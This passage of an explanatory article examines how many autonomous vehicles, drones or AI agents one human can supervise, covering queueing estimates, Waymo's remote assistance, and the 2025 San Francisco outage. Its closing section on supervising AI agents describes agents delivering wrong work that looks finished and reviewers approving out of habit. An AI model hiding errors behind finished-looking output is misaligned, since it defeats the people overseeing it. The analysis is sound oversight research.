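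Sharing aircraft among pilots also changes the result. If two pilots shared 24 of these air taxis, a call would wait about 25 seconds on average, according to the standard formula for a two-server queue. That is less than half the wait with one pilot and 12 aircraft. Each pilot would be just as busy, but a call would wait only when both were occupied. The calculation assumes that either pilot can take over any of the 24 aircraft without losing time in the switch.

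Researchers at NASA's Langley center and the Florida Institute of Technology also found that a larger fleet can change the operator's job. Aerospace America reports that they showed operators static mockups of a control station with ten vehicles. The operators expected so much information to seriously weaken their attention, and the researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would probably require a new interface. They based this on operators' opinions of still images and did not measure performance. One consultant who heard the presentation took it to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem. But Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the number depends on what the operator has to do, and that results for one kind of drone operation may not apply to another.

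## What does this work imply for robotaxi fleets and AI agents?

Robotaxi companies now face much the same staffing question as the military did with drones. Their cars have no driver but rely on remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the car, which still drives itself. In March 2026, Cummings argued in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that these companies were repeating mistakes the US military had made with its early drones.

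Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) lists five problems that Cummings drew from drone operations. One is workload. A person who monitors many drones can be overwhelmed when things go wrong and bored when nothing happens, and she expects the same of robotaxi staff. Another is communication delay. A Waymo operator once told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow in the video feed, but it had already turned red. The other three are training, emergency planning and confusing controls. No regulations cover the qualifications of the people who assist self-driving cars. For emergencies, some military drones can fly to a safe area or land by themselves if they lose contact.

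### A model of a dispatcher's workload

Cummings had studied the staffing of such centers at Duke University several years earlier, with funding from the US Department of Transportation. *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations* (Cummings, Li and colleagues, 2020) modelled a dispatcher who looks after a region's public roads and would also have to deal with self-driving vehicles.

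In their simulation, tasks arrive at irregular intervals and wait in a queue, and the dispatcher handles urgent ones first. The researchers interviewed staff at the North Carolina Turnpike Authority and elsewhere to find out how often each task comes up, how long it takes and how long it can wait. A message on an overhead sign, for example, can wait seven minutes, while paperwork can wait a whole shift. Working dispatchers reviewed the model of their current job, and the researchers adjusted it until the dispatchers thought it realistic.

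The researchers then added three tasks: moving a stuck vehicle by remote control, talking to its passengers and checking on convoys of self-driving trucks. They had no public data on how often these tasks would arise, so they used estimates. They also ran a worst case with three times as much of this work, in which overcautious cars cause more traffic conflicts. The table gives the average share of an eight-hour shift in which each dispatcher is busy:

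| Staffing | Normal day | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One dispatcher, current tasks | 76% | 76% |
| One dispatcher, with self-driving vehicles | 82% | 84% |
| One dispatcher, worst case | 93% | 97% |
| Two dispatchers sharing all tasks | 54% | 56% |
| Two dispatchers sharing all tasks, worst case | 71% | 82% |
| Two dispatchers, one only for self-driving vehicles | 76% and 15% | 76% and 20% |

A single dispatcher is already above the 70% warning level, so the researchers concluded that even a little extra work would probably require a second person. Hiring a specialist for self-driving vehicles would be a poor solution, because the regular dispatcher would stay as busy as before and the specialist would fall well below 30%, where the researchers expect boredom and distraction. Two people who share all the work avoid both problems, but they need more training and spend some time coordinating.

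The exact percentages are less reliable than this comparison. The report's text describes a clear rise in today's workload during emergencies, but its appendix shows none. The specialist's 15% is also hard to reconcile with the inputs, since three five-minute convoy checks an hour would alone take 25% of the time. Cummings and colleagues say the results apply only to this case and that every company or agency should model its own operation.

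### Waymo's reply

Senator Edward Markey compared the remote staff of Waymo, a Google subsidiary, to the dispatchers who oversee airline flights. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and, like Cummings, a former Navy pilot, rejected the analogy. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) calls it wrong because an aircraft dispatcher actively monitors a flight from start to finish, including its weather and mechanical condition, whereas Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor any car or group of cars.

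When the car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request. According to McNamara's letter to Markey, an available agent with the right certification usually answers within seconds, then returns to a shared pool. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving while it waits, and its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The software can also reject the agent's advice. A separate team in the United States handles collisions and emergency services.

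This arrangement makes the earlier experiments a poor guide to Waymo's limit. The finding that people do best when monitoring about five cars, for instance, concerns staff who have to notice problems themselves, whereas at Waymo the software detects them.

Awareness wait can still occur, but it now depends on the software. Koopman points out in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a robotaxi must determine when to request human help. Requesting it too often requires more staff and may delay trips, while failing to request it can be dangerous. If a car doesn't detect that it needs help, its problem never enters the queue, and hiring more people to answer requests won't shorten the wait.

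The car's ability to reject advice has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the software can detect bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman accepts that such agents do not steer the cars but argues that they perform parts of the driving task, such as judging whether a light is red, and so have a role in safety.

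Cummings's simulation requires only that tasks arrive, wait and take up someone's time, which is also how Waymo describes the work of its pool of agents. The case for modelling the agents' workload therefore doesn't depend on comparing them to aircraft dispatchers, who, as Waymo rightly says, watch different things.

### About a minute of help per car

Waymo reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If every car is in service and each agent is busy 70% of the time, or 42 minutes an hour, each car can get roughly one minute of help per hour.

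Some cars are always charging or parked, so those on the road could get more help. Calculating help per ride or per mile avoids this problem. Seventy agents on duty around the clock, each busy 70% of the time, provide about 8,200 hours of help a week. Waymo reported over 400,000 rides and four million miles a week, so the agents could provide at most about 74 seconds of help per ride, or one minute every eight miles.

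These are estimates of how much time the staff could give each car, not how much the cars use. Whether a minute per hour is more than enough depends on how often agents have to act and for how long. If a typical answer takes 15 seconds, a minute covers four answers per car per hour. A collision that occupies an agent for half an hour uses up the hourly allowance of 30 cars.

This ratio is easier to sustain than it looks because agents share the requests, which also helps when two pilots share a fleet of air taxis. If 70 agents share a single queue and each is busy 70% of the time, about 3 in 1,000 requests have to wait at all, according to the standard queueing formula. The formula assumes that cars run into trouble independently and that any agent can answer any request, which Waymo's certification system does not quite allow.

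Outsiders don't have the data to replace these assumptions. Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often staff intervene, and his office reports that all seven refused to say. Waymo called the detailed figures trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since most requests resolve on their own. That objection is reasonable, but Waymo could meet it by reporting how many requests agents answer and how long they spend on them.

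The ratio of vehicles to agents has probably changed since February. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. With the same 70 agents, that would be 57 to 64 vehicles per agent, and keeping the February ratio would take 93 to 105 agents. Waymo may need fewer, because it says software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile. But The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting new situations they have no script for as the company expands to more cities.

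If the cars need very little help, boredom becomes the greater risk. Waymo bans personal electronic devices from its operations floor, a sensible precaution given how often people in the four-hour drone study looked at their phones. Zoox comes closest to managing workload the way Cummings recommends. In its letter to Markey, the company says it tracks in real time how busy its staff are, and will call in more people or reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

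### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the outage caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed answers and, in some cases, added to congestion.

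This was queue wait across a city. The cars had detected the problem and requested help, but too many did so at once. Suppose the pool of 70 agents is busy 70% of the time and requests then double. There is now enough work for 98 agents, and after an hour at this rate, a new request will wait about 24 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long they waited.

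The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages there, or about two per car. According to the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, Waymo cars had to be retrieved by hand in at least 63 instances. Others delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for emergency services 31 times and that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

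Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the outage and the disabled traffic lights, and other cars were stuck too. Cummings puts more weight on the remote staff, and told Duncombe that Waymo's cars stopped because they were waiting to hear from their operators. Waymo and Cummings agree that answers came late, but disagree about how much of the gridlock this explains.

The outage also violated the assumption, used in both the fan-out formula and the pool calculation, that vehicles are independent. A single event caused hundreds of cars to send agents the same question. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another. Even a large pool of agents may struggle with such a jam if they handle each request separately.

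Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Removing requests shortens the queues, but the cars then make those judgments without a human check. Waymo also told the city's supervisors that it had created a system for prioritizing problems, but it would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

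Backup plans for a lost connection don't fully cover this kind of failure. Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose contact, but during the outage the problem was that nobody was free to answer. Aurora, which operates self-driving trucks, told Markey that its trucks must remain safe if a human fails to respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. A car stuck in gridlock on a city street may have nowhere to pull over. After the outage, Cummings said it showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

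### Supervising AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software. A person who runs several of them is also doing supervisory control. The fan-out formula applies fairly directly, except that interaction time includes reviewing an agent's work as well as answering its questions.

The following numbers are illustrative:

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Wait time | Fan-out |
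|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 30 min | 10 min | 0 min | 4 |
| Short tasks, with delays | 30 min | 10 min | 5 min | 3 |
| Long tasks, with delays | 120 min | 60 min | 5 min | 2.8 |

In the last row, the agents work alone four times as long, but the person can supervise slightly fewer of them because there is more work to review. A drone operator can redirect an aircraft without inspecting everything it did since the last command, but someone responsible for software an agent writes may have to read all of it, so interaction time can grow along with neglect time.

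An AI agent's requests for approval raise the same trade-off as Waymo's confirmation checks. An agent that must ask before every risky action will often have to wait, and a person who gets many requests may start to approve them out of habit, a form of automation bias. An agent that seldom asks saves time but leaves more of its mistakes for someone to find later. Agents built on the same model may also fail in the same way at the same time, as the robotaxis did during the power outage.

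The analogy is weakest for errors with no visible sign. A stranded robotaxi blocks a street and a forgotten drone circles, so someone can eventually see the problem. An agent that has misunderstood its task may deliver work that looks finished. Its awareness wait then lasts until somebody finds the error, possibly long after the supervisor has moved on to other work, and nobody can measure the wait until then.

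Cummings has warned that the language models behind AI agents are unpredictable, though not in connection with how many agents a person can supervise. She told Duncombe that such a model can answer the same question differently each time, and that people in medicine, transportation and defense underestimate how likely a wrong answer is. This unpredictability would make an agent's neglect time hard to establish, because one good run is weak evidence of how long the agent can safely be left alone on the next.

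Silent errors can also let poor supervision raise the calculated fan-out. If the person in the first row approved each piece of work after a one-minute glance, the figure would rise from 4 agents to 31. The formula counts only the time spent on each agent, so hasty approvals would look like an improvement unless someone also measured how many errors got through.
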